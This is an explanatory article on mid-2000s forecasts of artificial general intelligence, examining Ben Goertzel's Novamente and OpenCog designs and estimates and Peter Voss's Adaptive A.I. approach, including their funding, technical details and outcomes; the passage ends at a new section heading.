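# Mid-2000s timelines to artificial general intelligence and the debate over a simple path to it

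## What was being predicted in 2005, and by whom

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine able to learn and do the wide range of intellectual tasks that people can. Nobody had built one by 2005, and few computer scientists were trying, but a handful of researchers thought a dedicated group of roughly a dozen people could build one within about three to ten years. These researchers worked mostly outside universities, with little money, and disagreed about what internal design the machine would need.

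Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, led one of these groups. In a blog post of December 2, 2005, *More Venting about Scientific Narrowmindedness and Superintelligent Guinea Pigs*, he called AGI "very possible with 3-8 years effort" by a small, brilliant team with a good design. He did not believe in a simple path to it, but thought there was "at least one complex path", his own Novamente design, and probably many others. He complained that the little funding available tended to go to people willing to tell investors that a simple path existed.

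How soon artificial general intelligence would arrive and how simple its design would be were separate questions. Goertzel gave a short timeline for a complicated design because he regarded the high-level design as finished and expected to work out the details while building and testing it. Others in the same circles hoped that a single principle would provide most of what was needed.

### The name

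Goertzel and his colleague Cassio Pennachin distinguished general from narrow AI in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the opening chapter of a book they edited. They defined narrow AI as showing intelligence in one specialized area, such as chess, medical diagnosis or algebra. An AGI, by their definition, solves complex problems in many domains and runs itself, with "its own thoughts, worries, feelings, strengths, weaknesses and predispositions".

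The book gave the field its name. Its working title around 2002 was "Real AI", which Goertzel knew would start fights. He recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that he emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, suggested "artificial general intelligence". The editors passed over "strong AI", the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil's term, partly because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed an unfair label for a program as good at chess as Deep Blue. Philosophers also already used "strong AI" for the thesis that a system which behaves as if it has a mind really has one. Legg's phrase was spreading before the book came out. "AGI" appears in a mailing-list message of August 2002, *RE: Nightline comments on AI*, whose writer knew of only three projects that were actually building something.

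Somebody later showed Goertzel an earlier use of the term. Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had written of "advanced artificial general intelligence" in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about future arms races. He meant systems, conscious or not, that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can do any industrial or military work that would otherwise need a human mind, such as running a factory or planning a battle.

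A machine could therefore meet Gubrud's definition but not Pennachin and Goertzel's, because it lacked a will of its own. A third definition requires less present skill. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, wrote with Goertzel in 2007 that an AGI has "the potential to solve any problem in any domain, given proper experience". Wang (2007) quotes this line in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online overview he still updates, to answer critics who take "general" to mean "can solve everything". By this definition, a system that knows almost nothing might qualify if it can learn. Whether a forecast came true therefore depends on the definition used. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser observed in September 2026 that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while today's systems still lack faculties essential to others.

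### What AI could do in 2005

Narrow AI was doing well in 2005. In October, five vehicles drove themselves across 132 miles of desert in a race organized by the US Defense Department's research agency. The winner was Stanley, a Volkswagen that a Stanford laboratory had fitted with lasers, a camera and satellite positioning. Boyd (2005), in *Winning car needs no driver*, reported that AI was also used in bank-fraud detection, mortgage decisions, Walmart's supply chain and Google's search engine. NASA had used an evolutionary program to search millions of possible antenna designs for one to put on a set of satellites.

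John Markoff of the *New York Times* attributed the race result largely to a shift in methods from logic and hand-written rules toward probability and statistics. Within hours, BillK (2005) pasted Markoff's article into a futurist mailing list, in *Re: Any progress towards AI at all?*. He was replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the people forecasting AGI, who had just written there that most of the problems he cared about were unsolvable in current formal frameworks, even with unlimited computing power.

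None of this had produced a machine with general intelligence. Marvin Minsky, one of the field's senior figures, told the American Association for Artificial Intelligence that summer that there was "no program that shows the resourcefulness of a 2-year-old", Boyd reported. Pennachin and Goertzel likewise said that programs could check theorems in particular kinds of logic, but that none was good at mathematical reasoning in general.

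Earlier attempts at general intelligence had not gone well. The General Problem Solver broke a goal into smaller and smaller subgoals until simple rules of thumb could handle each one. It could solve puzzles like the Towers of Hanoi but did not learn. Cyc, which Doug Lenat started in the mid-1980s, employed trained staff to type common-sense knowledge into a database in logical form. The result was useful, but Pennachin and Goertzel judged that it covered only a small part of what a mind needs. They also wrote that none of the approaches in their own book had "yet proved itself successful".

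### Why most academics stayed away

Given AI's record, avoiding the goal of general intelligence was a reasonable career choice. Mainstream AI had moved to specialized problems in the 1970s and 1980s, which Wang attributed partly to researchers recognizing how hard the general problem was. Commercial and government funding then dried up in the mid-1980s. Alan Mackworth, president of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence in 2005, told Boyd that people had become "embarrassed to call themselves AI researchers". Goertzel told Musser that anyone who talked about building real thinking machines in those years was considered "a nutcase". Pennachin and Goertzel wrote that such work had a reputation similar to that of perpetual motion machines, which they thought unfair because physics rules out perpetual motion, while no known science rules out AGI.

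Specialized work was also profitable. In *Rethinking artificial intelligence*, the psychologist Steven Pinker complained to MIT News that since the 1980s the field had focused more on getting software to market than on principles of intelligence. Many researchers did not think they had abandoned the goal of general intelligence, because they assumed that solving narrow problems one at a time would eventually achieve it.

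Pennachin and Goertzel disputed this last assumption. They argued that the best way to build one ability in isolation is often very different from the best way to build it as part of an integrated mind, so a collection of narrow successes may not fit together. The argument is plausible, but in 2005 nobody had demonstrated it, because no integrated system had yet beaten the specialized ones at much of anything. A cautious academic could accept the point and still wait for somebody else to try building an integrated system first.

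### The people who did make forecasts

Some of the first people to pursue human-level AI had started companies, including Goertzel, with Novamente, and Peter Voss, who ran Adaptive A.I. Jeff Hawkins, the inventor of the PalmPilot, announced a third company, Numenta, on March 24, 2005. Newspapers across the country carried the announcement because Hawkins was rich and respected. The computer scientist Peter Kassan opened a skeptical essay with it, and argued that human-level AI was still far off.

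Yudkowsky and the internet entrepreneur Brian Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a charity, in 2000. They had met on the Extropy mailing list, a forum for people who expected technology to transform human life. The institute's name refers to the singularity, a supposed point at which smarter-than-human machines speed up technical progress beyond anything people can foresee. Much of the argument about timelines took place on mailing lists like Extropy and SL4, where company founders, amateurs and professors could answer one another within hours.

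Several of the thirteen active AGI projects that Wang listed in June 2007 were long-running academic programs such as Soar and ACT-R, which model human thinking. Around 40 researchers from inside and outside universities met on May 20 and 21, 2006, in North Bethesda, Maryland, at a workshop run by Goertzel's nonprofit, the Artificial General Intelligence Research Institute. According to KurzweilAI's *PowerPoints for First Artificial General Intelligence workshop available* (2006), the speakers included Stan Franklin of the University of Memphis, Sam Adams of IBM, and Hugo de Garis, who wanted to evolve artificial brains in hardware.

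Goertzel (2007), who had organized the workshop and wanted it to succeed, thought that the gap between academics and futurists was small, and that many of the academics cared more about superhuman AI than they liked to admit at work. He estimated that at a mainstream AI conference of 2,000 people, perhaps 50 would now talk about human-level general intelligence. The blogger LaBlogga (2006), in *Seminal Singularity and AGI events*, was less impressed by the workshop and by a summit at Stanford the week before, seeing people who thought in isolation from one another, lacked a shared vocabulary, and preferred theory to action. The community still grew, and more than 130 people attended *The First Conference on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI-08)* in March 2008.

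Agreement among these people probably shouldn't carry much weight, because ten short estimates from such a group are closer to two or three independent opinions. Legg had worked for Goertzel, Wang edited a book with him, and Yudkowsky wrote a chapter for another. Bruce Klein, who helped organize the workshop, was president of Goertzel's company and director of his nonprofit. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy (2016) reviewed a collection of individual AI forecasts and found that about 70% came from three groups, one of them a tight-knit set of futurists that emerged in the 1990s. Selection also favored short estimates, because someone who thought AGI was a century away had little reason to found a company to build it.

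They agreed very little, however, about designs. Pennachin and Goertzel noted that the approaches in their book contradicted one another, so many of the contributors had to be wrong about something important. They conceded that "researchers' intuitions about the prospects of their AI projects are highly chancy".

### Two meanings of "simple"

Goertzel's complaint about simple paths was partly about selling a design to investors. Potential investors had talked with him at length that November but made no serious offer, and he suspected that they could not easily follow the design. There was also a technical dispute, which is hard to follow because "simple" can describe either the program that people write or the finished mind, after the program has learned.

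Suppose programmers write a learning program L and run it on a body of experience D, and call the finished system M. A standard measure of the complexity of an object, which Andrei Kolmogorov and others developed in the 1960s, is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Write that length as K(M). Anyone who has L and D can rerun the learning and get M back, so

K(M) ≤ |L| + |D| + c

where |L| and |D| are the lengths of the program and the data, and c is a small constant. If L fills a page and D fills a library, M can be almost as complicated as the library. **A short learning program can therefore produce a very complicated mind.** Pointing out how much an adult human knows, or how tangled the brain's wiring is, does not refute somebody who thinks that L is short.

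The inequality also limits where complexity can come from. If a mind has to contain a great deal, either programmers put it there or the system learned it. Cyc's staff typed it in. Hawkins's design was a tree of units that all ran the same learning procedure and would pick up everything else from experience. Yudkowsky took the opposite view in a 1999 message, which Finney quoted in his reply, *Re: Singularity?* (1999). Yudkowsky wrote that the human mind is enormously complex in its "lines" of neural program, "not content, but code", meaning that L itself is long. Goertzel, who thought nobody else fully appreciated his own design, took the same view.

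The history of Soar offered some evidence for that side. For years its developers had tried to minimize the number of separate mechanisms, with one way of storing permanent knowledge and one way of learning. By 2007, according to the project description that Wang collected, they were reconsidering. They wanted the system to capture all the knowledge available to it while it ran, and this was leading them to four kinds of learning and three kinds of long-term memory. But Soar's knowledge takes the form of explicit rules and symbols, so its troubles are weak evidence about a short program of another type with far more data to learn from.

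### Years from now, and years once funded

Goertzel's "three to eight years" referred to years of work by a team he could not pay, not to a date between 2008 and 2013. In the same post, he acknowledged that the money might never come. A year earlier, Goertzel (2004), in *FW: [agi] Artificial General Intelligence Research - Help Wanted*, had told the SL4 list that financing AGI out of consulting income was "massively" too slow. He later wrote that, as far as he could recall, every projection he had made for his own work assumed adequate funding.

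This forecast is conditional on funding, so turning it into a calendar date also requires an estimate of when, if ever, the money will arrive. The absence of AGI by 2013 does not show that Goertzel was wrong, because he did not predict an unconditional date.

A forecast whose condition is never met cannot fail, but for the same reason it cannot earn credit. The condition "following a good design" is also vague. If a funded team had worked for eight years and failed, a defender could always have replied that the design was not good enough. Testing such a claim takes indirect evidence, such as whether parts of the design worked or what happened to similar projects that were funded.

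People who repeat a forecast also tend to drop its conditions, and sometimes the forecaster does too. In 2006 Goertzel gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity". The New Atlantis (2009) reported that at a summit three years later he announced he had seven years left. The reporter added that the original figure was ten years "if we really tried". Goertzel may have been joking, but if the serious effort had not begun by 2009, his original forecast still implied a wait of ten years.

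## Novamente: a complex design and an estimate of three to eight years

Goertzel wrote his December 2005 post after a frustrating day of explaining to medical researchers how software from Biomind, his bioinformatics venture, could find combinations of genes that separate sick patients from healthy ones. Although the software already ran, he could not get them to follow its methods. He wrote in the same post that Novamente was "one or two orders of magnitude subtler" and that even his own team had missed most of the subtlety.

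Goertzel thought the investors had reasons besides the design's complexity for making no offer that November. He accused some people of selling a simple path to AGI but did not name them. He feared "Babbagedom" for Novamente, a reference to Charles Babbage, who designed a general-purpose mechanical computer in the 1830s but never managed to build it.

The comparison to Babbage is flattering, because later engineers could confirm that his ideas were sound. When only the inventor fully understands a design, nobody else can check it, so the investors' caution was reasonable whether or not the design was good.

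### One network, several ways of learning

Novamente was a program for a network of ordinary computers. Its main idea was to let very different methods of thinking work on one shared store of knowledge. In *Virtual Easter Egg Hunting*, Goertzel described this store as a network of nodes and links, both called Atoms. A node could stand for an object, a sensation, a number, a procedure or a general concept, and most nodes had no English name. A link could record a logical relation, such as one thing being a kind of another, or that two Atoms tended to be useful at the same time.

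Each Atom carries two pairs of numbers. One pair gives a probability and the weight of evidence behind it, so the system can distinguish a belief based on ten observations from the same belief based on ten thousand. The other pair gives the Atom's estimated importance now and in the long run. The system stores skills instead as small programs in its own language, and it can convert facts into programs and back.

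Goertzel wanted four main kinds of algorithm to work on this network. One of them, pattern mining, looks for combinations of Atoms that turn up often or surprisingly. Another, Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN), draws uncertain conclusions from links. Suppose the network holds a link from A to B with strength s_AB, meaning the probability of B given A, and a link from B to C with strength s_BC. Ordinary probability theory then gives the strength of a new link from A to C:

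s_AC = s_AB · s_BC + (1 − s_AB) · (s_C − s_B · s_BC) / (1 − s_B)

Here s_B and s_C are the overall probabilities of B and C. The first term covers the cases where B holds, and the second covers the cases where it does not. The formula assumes that A affects C only through B.

For example, let A be "I carry the ball to the teacher", B "the teacher has the ball" and C "I get a reward". If s_AB is 0.9, s_BC is 0.8, s_B is 0.1 and s_C is 0.2, the new link from A to C has a strength of about 0.73. PLN can also make weaker inferences of other kinds. From "ravens are birds" and "ravens are black" it can infer, with little confidence, that birds are black.

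For skills that are easier to find by trial than by reasoning, Goertzel had MOSES, which Moshe Looks developed in a 2006 doctoral thesis. MOSES generates a population of small programs, tests them and keeps the best. It then builds a statistical model of what the best programs have in common and uses it to generate the next population.

The remaining algorithm was an artificial economy that decided where the system spent its effort. Atoms hold two currencies, one for short-term and one for long-term importance. Goertzel gave the update for an Atom's long-term currency, which in words is:

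new balance = old balance − rent × memory used + fee × number of uses + rewards

The system keeps charging rent to an Atom that nothing uses, so the Atom loses currency. When memory runs short, the system deletes the Atoms with the least currency. Short-term currency determines which Atoms the reasoning processes use next, and an Atom passes some of its currency to related Atoms that may be useful.

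This economy may have been the most important part of the design, because automated reasoning is hard to direct toward useful conclusions. A network with a million links contains about 500 billion pairs of links. Even if only one pair in a thousand shares a node and can yield a conclusion, there are 500 million possible next steps, nearly all of them useless.

Goertzel also hoped that the system would develop a stable model of itself without anyone programming it directly. He expected this model to form over many rounds of combining ideas into new ones and then looking for simpler explanations of the results, including explanations of the system's own behavior. He admitted that such speculation was "difficult to validate scientifically" at that stage. Yudkowsky criticized this sort of appeal to emergence as a substitute for knowing why a design should work.

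### Learning to fetch

Goertzel planned to raise Novamente like a child. Goertzel (2007) described a simulated world, running on an open-source video game engine, in which the AI controls one humanoid figure and a human teacher controls another. He chose a simulation over a robot because it cost less and suited a team spread across several countries. In *Post-Embodied AI*, he proposed combining a simple body with lessons in ordinary language and formal knowledge loaded from databases, so that the system would not have to learn everything through its body.

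The game of fetch shows how he meant the parts to work together. The teacher throws a ball and wants it back. Pattern mining finds situations that recur in the system's perceptions, such as standing next to the ball or holding it. PLN links these situations to reward, then works backward: a reward follows returning the ball, returning it requires holding it, and holding it requires walking over to it. Another process turns this chain of beliefs into a small program, which the system runs. If the program works badly, MOSES can try variations. When the teacher gives a reward, the economy credits the Atoms and procedures that contributed, so the system finds them sooner next time.

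The experiment Goertzel's team ran used much less of the design. According to *Probabilistic Logic Based Reinforcement Learning of Simple Embodied Behaviors*, the system relied mainly on PLN, with pattern mining for perception and a program interpreter to control the figure. The teacher gave repeated partial rewards, and the system learned to play. The team left out evolutionary learning and the attention economy to show what PLN could do on its own. The result is therefore decent evidence that PLN can learn simple behavior, but it barely supports Goertzel's larger claim that the parts would together produce general intelligence.

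A different experiment did combine two of the methods. In the simulated world, MOSES learned that if one thing is near a second and the second is near a third, then the first is somewhat near the third. The team then typed in English sentences about which countries are near each other, and a separate language program translated them into links. PLN applied the rule about objects to the countries and concluded that Korea is slightly near Pakistan, by way of China. This transferred knowledge from one domain to another, which was the purpose of the shared network. But the system transferred only one rule, and people had built the translator that represented the two domains in a similar way.

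Besides fetch, the partial system could play tag, match words to objects and pass a test that the psychologist Jean Piaget devised for infants. In that test, an adult hides a toy several times in one spot and then, in full view, hides it in another. Young babies keep looking in the first spot. Goertzel wrote that the program managed these tasks "in various cases". He acknowledged that PLN had only crude ways of choosing its next inference, that MOSES and PLN did not yet work together fully, and that the attention economy, which had to handle the 500 million next steps, was an incomplete prototype. He thought the system could not get beyond an infant's level without that economy.

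Goertzel's long-term aim was an artificial scientist that could read the internet and make discoveries with human colleagues. He conjectured that science needs no mental machinery beyond what it takes to hunt for Easter eggs with other people in a robust, adaptive, "socially and reflectively aware way". Human children offer some support for this, since the brain that hunts for eggs at four may do physics at thirty. But the conjecture depends mostly on the requirement that the hunt be done in this way. Building a machine that understood itself and its companions as well as a four-year-old does would already solve most of the problem, and playing fetch requires less, since a dog can do it.

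### Does limited computing power require a messy mind?

Goertzel expected any workable design to be complicated because real machines have limited computing power. With unlimited power, a short program could be generally intelligent by trying every possible explanation of what it observes and every possible plan. A real machine cannot do this and needs shortcuts, and the shortcuts that help with recognizing a face are not much use for planning a journey or understanding a sentence. A mind with limited resources should therefore contain a variety of methods, plus machinery for sharing results among them and deciding which to run. In their chapter on Novamente in the 2007 book, Goertzel and Pennachin listed simple algorithms as something that narrow AI sometimes has and AGI does not.

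In another chapter of the same book, Wang accepted the premise of this argument but drew a very different design from it, which makes his chapter a good test of the argument. He defined intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources. His Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, or NARS, has one language, one logic and one memory. Tasks compete for processor time, and the system forgets knowledge that keeps losing the competition. NARS has no fixed algorithm for any task. Its next step depends on which relevant piece of knowledge happens to come up, so it can spend more processing on the same question when it is idle than when it is busy.

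Wang expected many features of human thinking to follow from this "simple and unified foundation". He had worked on NARS since 1983 and still called it far from complete, so it was not evidence that one logic is enough. But its design did show that a system can account for limited resources without several built-in kinds of learning. In both systems, ideas compete for processing time, and limited resources alone may require nothing more.

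The argument also has a gap where the two meanings of "simple" differ. Limited computing power means that M, the finished mind, must contain a variety of shortcuts, but it doesn't follow that programmers must write them into L, the learning program. A short L might discover the shortcuts from experience, if somebody can pay for the computing required. Designing structure by hand is partly a way to save that money. Goertzel's reasoning was therefore strongest for a small team with a few machines, and it gets weaker as computing gets cheaper.

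There is also some tension between a complex design and a short timeline. In 2010 Goertzel argued that if all the parts of his design worked roughly as expected, the whole should reach human-level intelligence, and that each part very likely would work. But if there are ten essential parts, each with an independent 90% chance of working, the chance that all ten work is only about 35%, and the whole might still fall short of human-level intelligence if they did. A team can replace a part that fails, so these odds don't show that the project was hopeless, but replacing parts takes time, and Goertzel was forecasting how long the work would take. He acknowledged in the same year that several problems, each large enough for a doctoral thesis, were still open.

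### Minsky's society and Goertzel's tighter team

Marvin Minsky had long been the best-known advocate of the view that the mind is complicated. In *The Society of Mind*, published in the 1980s, he described the mind as a large collection of small agents, none of them intelligent alone. In *The Emotion Machine* (2006), he focused on resourcefulness, which he traced to having many ways to think and switching when one fails. Processes he called critics recognize the kind of problem the mind faces, and others, called selectors, turn on a way of thinking suited to it. He also treated emotions as ways of thinking. Anger, for instance, switches some mental resources on and others off.

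Goertzel agreed that a mind needs many different processes, but he worried about how they would fit together. He thought a design was unlikely to succeed if several research teams each built the best component they could and someone then connected them. In his view, the designer had to work out every part "with a specific view toward causing the whole to behave appropriately". In Novamente, the processes that reason, search for programs and assign importance all read and change the same Atoms, so each can use the others' intermediate results.

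This objection applies better to loosely assembled systems than to Minsky, who also thought about coordination. He proposed that when a group of agents solves a problem, the mind attaches a sort of switch to the group so that it can turn the same agents on again later. Novamente had a very similar process, which created a new Atom linked to every Atom in a group whose members tended to be important at the same time. But Minsky wrote a theory of what minds contain, whereas Goertzel had programmers working on a software design.

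Goertzel and Pennachin also disagreed with Minsky about hardware. They reported his conjecture that AGI could probably run on a 1-megahertz personal computer if someone knew the right design, but they believed that computers were only just becoming powerful enough. People who believed in complex designs could therefore disagree about how much computing power AGI needed and when it would arrive.

### The estimates and their conditions

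Goertzel gave many estimates over two decades. They are hard to compare because both the goal and the condition kept changing.

| When | Estimate | Goal | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2004, published 2007 | 1–2 years of programming, then teaching | An autonomous AGI | None stated |
| December 2005 | 3–8 years | AGI | A small, brilliant team with a good design |
| 2006 | 10 years | A "positive singularity" | "If we really, really try" |
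| Early 2007 | 5 years | AGI from Novamente | Enough funding, and everything goes right |
| Early 2007 | 2020 | AGI from computer science methods | A concerted, funded effort in the field |
| 2008 | 3–10 years | Human-level AGI from OpenCogPrime, Novamente's successor | Adequate funding |
| 2010 | About 5 years | An AGI "toddler" | $25 million and 33 people |
| 2024 | 3–8 years, most likely 2029 or 2030 | Human-level AGI, whoever builds it | None stated |

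Goertzel and Pennachin wrote that Novamente was completely designed and partly built, and that finishing the code would take one to two years. They did not estimate how long the teaching that followed would take. By early 2007, Goertzel judged that the implementation was "maybe 40 percent complete". The project had been spare-time work since 2001 and had only just gained three full-time staff, so the delay reflects staffing as much as the design.

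He did not claim that his estimate was precise. In the 2007 talk he pointed out that Microsoft could not predict how long the next version of Windows would take, said that 2020 "has a nice ring to it", and admitted that his audience might think he had picked the year out of a hat. He expected the alternative, learning how the brain works and copying it, to take until about 2040 because neuroscientists did not understand higher thought. He said the computer science approach was riskier, since the designs might fail, but did not have to wait for advances in neuroscience.

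In a 2008 online discussion, he said that $10 million a year for a decade would be "ample" to find out with reasonable confidence whether the design was adequate for human-level AGI. With care and without much bad luck, he thought, $1.5 million a year might be enough to go at full speed and get "amazing results", though not necessarily AGI, in as little as three years. He also said that being wrong about the timeline by a factor of five would make little difference to him, but a factor of ten might lead him to work on brain scanning or quantum computers instead. A factor of five would stretch a forecast of 3 to 10 years to one of 15 to 50 years.

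The 2010 estimate was the most carefully costed. Goertzel wanted 10 AI programmers, 5 people for the underlying software, 5 for robotics, 5 for virtual worlds, 5 in support and 3 to run the project. At $130,000 each, the 33 of them would cost $4.3 million a year, which he rounded up to $5 million to cover hardware and an office. Five years would cost $25 million, or as little as $10 million outside the United States. He acknowledged that it might take three years, or seven or eight. By then the goal had narrowed to an AI with a toddler's abilities, although he thought reaching an adult level from there might not take much longer.

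At a conference in Panama in 2024, Goertzel gave the same range as he had in 2005. Al-Sibai, in *Artificial Superintelligence Could Arrive by 2027, Scientist Predicts*, reported that he found it "quite plausible" that human-level AGI would arrive within three to eight years, and possibly by 2027. *Life* magazine had attributed the same interval to Minsky in 1970. Goertzel's 2005 estimate was of how long a team like his would need once someone funded it, whereas his 2024 forecast was about when anyone would build AGI, and it has a fixed deadline of 2032. He made the later forecast after several years of rapid progress in language models, which he had not built and did not think would lead to AGI by themselves.

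### What the team built, and with what money

Goertzel had been well funded for a brief period before Novamente. His earlier company, Webmind, had more than 120 employees according to Goertzel, and 45 people worked on AGI research there at some point between 1998 and 2001, more than the 33 he asked for in 2010. If all 45 had stayed for three years, that would be 135 person-years, compared with 165 in the 2010 plan. The company left behind a prototype and, as he said, some lessons about what not to do. Goertzel described the 2010 design as the same one he had been refining since about 1996, so Webmind is hard to dismiss as a test of a different design, although he could reply that its lessons had greatly improved the design.

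Novamente never had that kind of backing. *Goertzel CV May 2021* (Goertzel, 2021) records a staff of 15 programmers and scientists, but most of the work was for customers. The National Institutes of Health and an Army intelligence command paid for pattern mining and language analysis, and Goertzel said none of his customers wanted to fund a system that could understand itself. With three full-time people, the 2010 plan's 165 person-years of work would have taken 55 years.

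Novamente also tried to sell its technology. HowStuffWorks reported that in September 2007 the company and a partner announced virtual pets for online worlds like *Second Life* that would get smarter by interacting with their owners. An owner could show a dog how to fetch, kick a ball or dance. The dog tried slightly different versions of the movements and kept whichever version earned the most praise. Goertzel listed an online children's game as the pets' first market, with a launch planned for April 2010. The pets learned from people only within a small set of movements and did not develop into anything more general.

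Goertzel started OpenCog, an open-source successor, in 2008. The Singularity Institute and Novamente each paid for some of the work, and volunteers did the rest. By 2010 he estimated that his teams had implemented about 40% of the new design, "depending on how you measure it". The earlier 40% figure, from 2007, was for the Novamente software, whereas the 2010 figure was for a revised and larger plan, so the two do not show three years without progress. Neither figure measured intelligence, and Goertzel warned that 40% of a brain does not do 40% of what a brain does. He added that the finished parts were mostly those that had been useful to paying customers.

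If he was right about that, a potential funder could not judge the design from a partial system, because a correct design and a hopeless one would both look unimpressive at 40% complete. Goertzel recognized this problem. He had met several people rich enough to pay for the project, but he supposed that they would ask at a local university and hear that human-level AI was centuries away. He needed a demonstration as striking as Sputnik and could not afford to build one. The OpenCog roadmap of the time nevertheless scheduled "Full-On Human Level AGI" for 2019 to 2021. The project received funding for a handful of full-time people in Hong Kong for two years, but those dates passed without a human-level system.

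In 2017 Goertzel co-founded SingularityNET, an online marketplace where AI programs can sell services to people and to one another, with payments in its own cryptocurrency. The company's first sale of the currency, that December, raised about $36 million, which was more than the $25 million he had asked for seven years earlier and slightly more than the $35 million he had quoted for doing the work in Silicon Valley. His group then began to rewrite OpenCog from the ground up as OpenCog Hyperon. Hyperon keeps the shared network of Atoms and adds a new programming language whose programs are part of the network, so the system can inspect and rewrite them. The group was still developing it in 2025.

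Whether the funding condition was ever met depends on how one counts this money. If the sale met it, the eight years ended in December 2025 without Hyperon becoming a human-level AGI. Goertzel can fairly object that SingularityNET also had to build a marketplace, and that the 2010 budget assumed 33 people working on a single goal for five years. On a strict reading, nobody ever ran the experiment he proposed. But Webmind had the people for about three years and SingularityNET had the money, which makes it harder to believe that funding was the main thing missing.

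## Adaptive A.I.: Peter Voss's direct path and an estimate of three to six years

Peter Voss gave an estimate close to Goertzel's but attached no condition about money. Early in 2006, Voss (2006) wrote that "No fundamental technology still needs to be invented" and that AGI would arrive in less than ten years. His company, Adaptive A.I., projected three to six years, or roughly 2009 to 2012. He expected the machine to reason much better than people do. He thought its rise would take months rather than years once it was ready to learn by itself.

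Before working on AI, Voss built a software company in South Africa and took it public on the Johannesburg Stock Exchange. Danaylov (2014), in *Peter Voss on AI*, writes that Voss sold his interest in the company in 1993, studied philosophy, psychology and computer science, and started Adaptive A.I. in 2001. Shane Legg worked there for a time.

### A short list of abilities

Voss set out his design in an essay for the book that Goertzel and Pennachin were editing. Voss (2002), in *Essentials of general intelligence*, defined general intelligence as the basic skills that let a system acquire knowledge and skills in almost any field. How much it already knows matters little by this definition. He thought a system needed senses, a memory, some way of acting, and five abilities:

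- to remember and recognize patterns that reflect real features of the world
- to relate patterns by similarity, difference and association
- to learn and perform actions
- to evaluate feedback from a system of goals and store the result
- to adjust its own settings, such as how fast it learns

Voss designed the system to store everything it learns in one network, with no separate database of facts or library of programmed skills. The system turns whatever it senses into a list of numbers, one for each feature, such as the size, color and speed of a ball. It compares this list with stored patterns. If one is close enough, the system shifts it slightly toward the new pattern, which Voss called "nudging". Links record which patterns occurred together or in sequence, and activating one pattern makes related ones easier to recognize.

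Actions are patterns in the same network. The system learns them from a teacher or by random exploration, connects them to situations, and strengthens or weakens the connections according to feedback. It also deletes patterns that turn out not to matter.

Voss claimed that these five abilities were a sufficient foundation, and that language, logic and abstract thought would all be elaborations of them. He called this claim controversial, and his timeline depended heavily on it. If language needs some further mechanism, a team could build all five abilities and still have a system that, like a clever animal, lacks language.

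### Animals first

Voss wanted to reach the animal level before attempting anything distinctively human. His team would build a software framework, then the memory, then each basic ability separately, and then combine them. He called pursuing language, formal logic and robotics at this stage "a costly sideshow".

Voss planned three early tests in a simple two-dimensional virtual world. In one, the system would watch over a building, learn what normal conditions looked like, and distinguish minor disturbances from serious ones. In another, it would move an eye on spoken command and name at least a hundred objects. The third was a maze with hidden rewards and moving obstacles. Voss acknowledged that other programs had already done all these things, but he wanted one engine to do them without task-specific programming, which would have been a good test of generality. The essay reports no scores.

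Voss started with animals because he thought people differ from them only modestly. He cited genetics, the short time human evolution took, and child development. But a small step from ape to human helps only a team that has already built a system with an ape's intelligence, and evolution took hundreds of millions of years to reach that level. Voss wrote in 2002 that his near-term work "barely approaches higher-level animal cognition".

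This order of work also helps explain why he considered existing hardware adequate. His prototypes used little data at low resolution, and he designed the system to select what to attend to. He thought it didn't need sharp senses or nimble limbs, since Helen Keller and Stephen Hawking had managed without them. An ordinary PC with a 2-gigahertz processor and 512 megabytes of memory could process several complex patterns a second against more than a million stored features. Those figures were for prototypes, and Voss expected a system with human-level capacity to need "very substantial resources".

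### Was there really nothing left to invent?

The 2002 essay partly supports the claim that no fundamental technology was missing. Voss drew on published methods for storing examples, growing networks and handling imprecise categories. He described his key innovation as the way he selected and integrated these methods.

However, he also listed crucial areas that he considered "sadly under-researched", including learning continuously without a teacher, handling patterns in time, networks that change their own shape, and systems that tune their own settings. These covered a good part of what his engine had to do. His claim holds if he meant that some version of each technique existed, but then it is little help in estimating how long the work would take.

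Voss later described the work differently in an interview from the first half of 2026, Boom Room's *The Man Who Named AGI Says We're Doing AI Wrong*. He said that the company took nothing off the shelf and had to design its learning, generalization and prediction algorithms from scratch so that they would work together. He still maintained that no fundamental technology had been missing. But when a team has to design all its main algorithms itself, integration is hard to distinguish from invention.

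### An estimate nobody outside could check

Voss left some algorithmic details out of the essay because they belonged to the company. He described the method for acquiring patterns, for example, only as a "proprietary adaptation" of lazy learning, a family of methods that store examples and compare new cases with them when needed.

A small case shows why such details matter. Voss borrowed the idea of a self-organizing network from Growing Neural Gas, an algorithm that Bernd Fritzke published in 1995. It moves the stored pattern p that is nearest to a new input x by a small fraction ε of the difference:

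new p = p + ε(x − p)

If the stored speed of a ball is 10, the next ball moves at 12 and ε is 0.05, the stored speed becomes 10.1. Voss's system also needed a tolerance for how different an input could be before it counted as a new kind of thing. The system would confuse balls with oranges if the tolerance were too wide, and would treat every view of the same ball as a new object if it were too narrow. Voss wrote that the system adjusts this tolerance as it runs, but the essay doesn't give the rule.

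A company has good reasons to keep such rules from its competitors. But secrecy left outsiders with only a list of goals and an estimate of three to six years. To judge whether that estimate was realistic, they would have needed to know which parts worked, how well, and how quickly they were improving. Without that information, a reader in 2006 could do little more than consider the poor record of similar promises.

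Results on an independent test could have made up for some of this without exposing any code, but Voss wrote in 2002 that the field had no agreed measure of low-level general intelligence. In *Concepts is All You Need*, Voss and Jovanović (2023) recommended that an outside party design such tests, so that developers would not just test what their system could already do.

In that paper they reported the company's own test. They gave 419 simple statements to their system, Aigo, and to two language models, then asked 737 questions about them. Aigo scored about 89%, Claude 2 about 35% and GPT-4 less than 1%. Voss attributed GPT-4's failure to its small working memory of 8,000 tokens, or roughly 6,000 words, so the test partly measured how much text each system could keep available. Claude 2 had room for over ten times as much and still did badly, which makes the result harder to dismiss. But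 Aigo's makers were selling the ability to remember facts about customers, which is only one of the abilities on Voss's list.

### Between one equation and a crowd of modules

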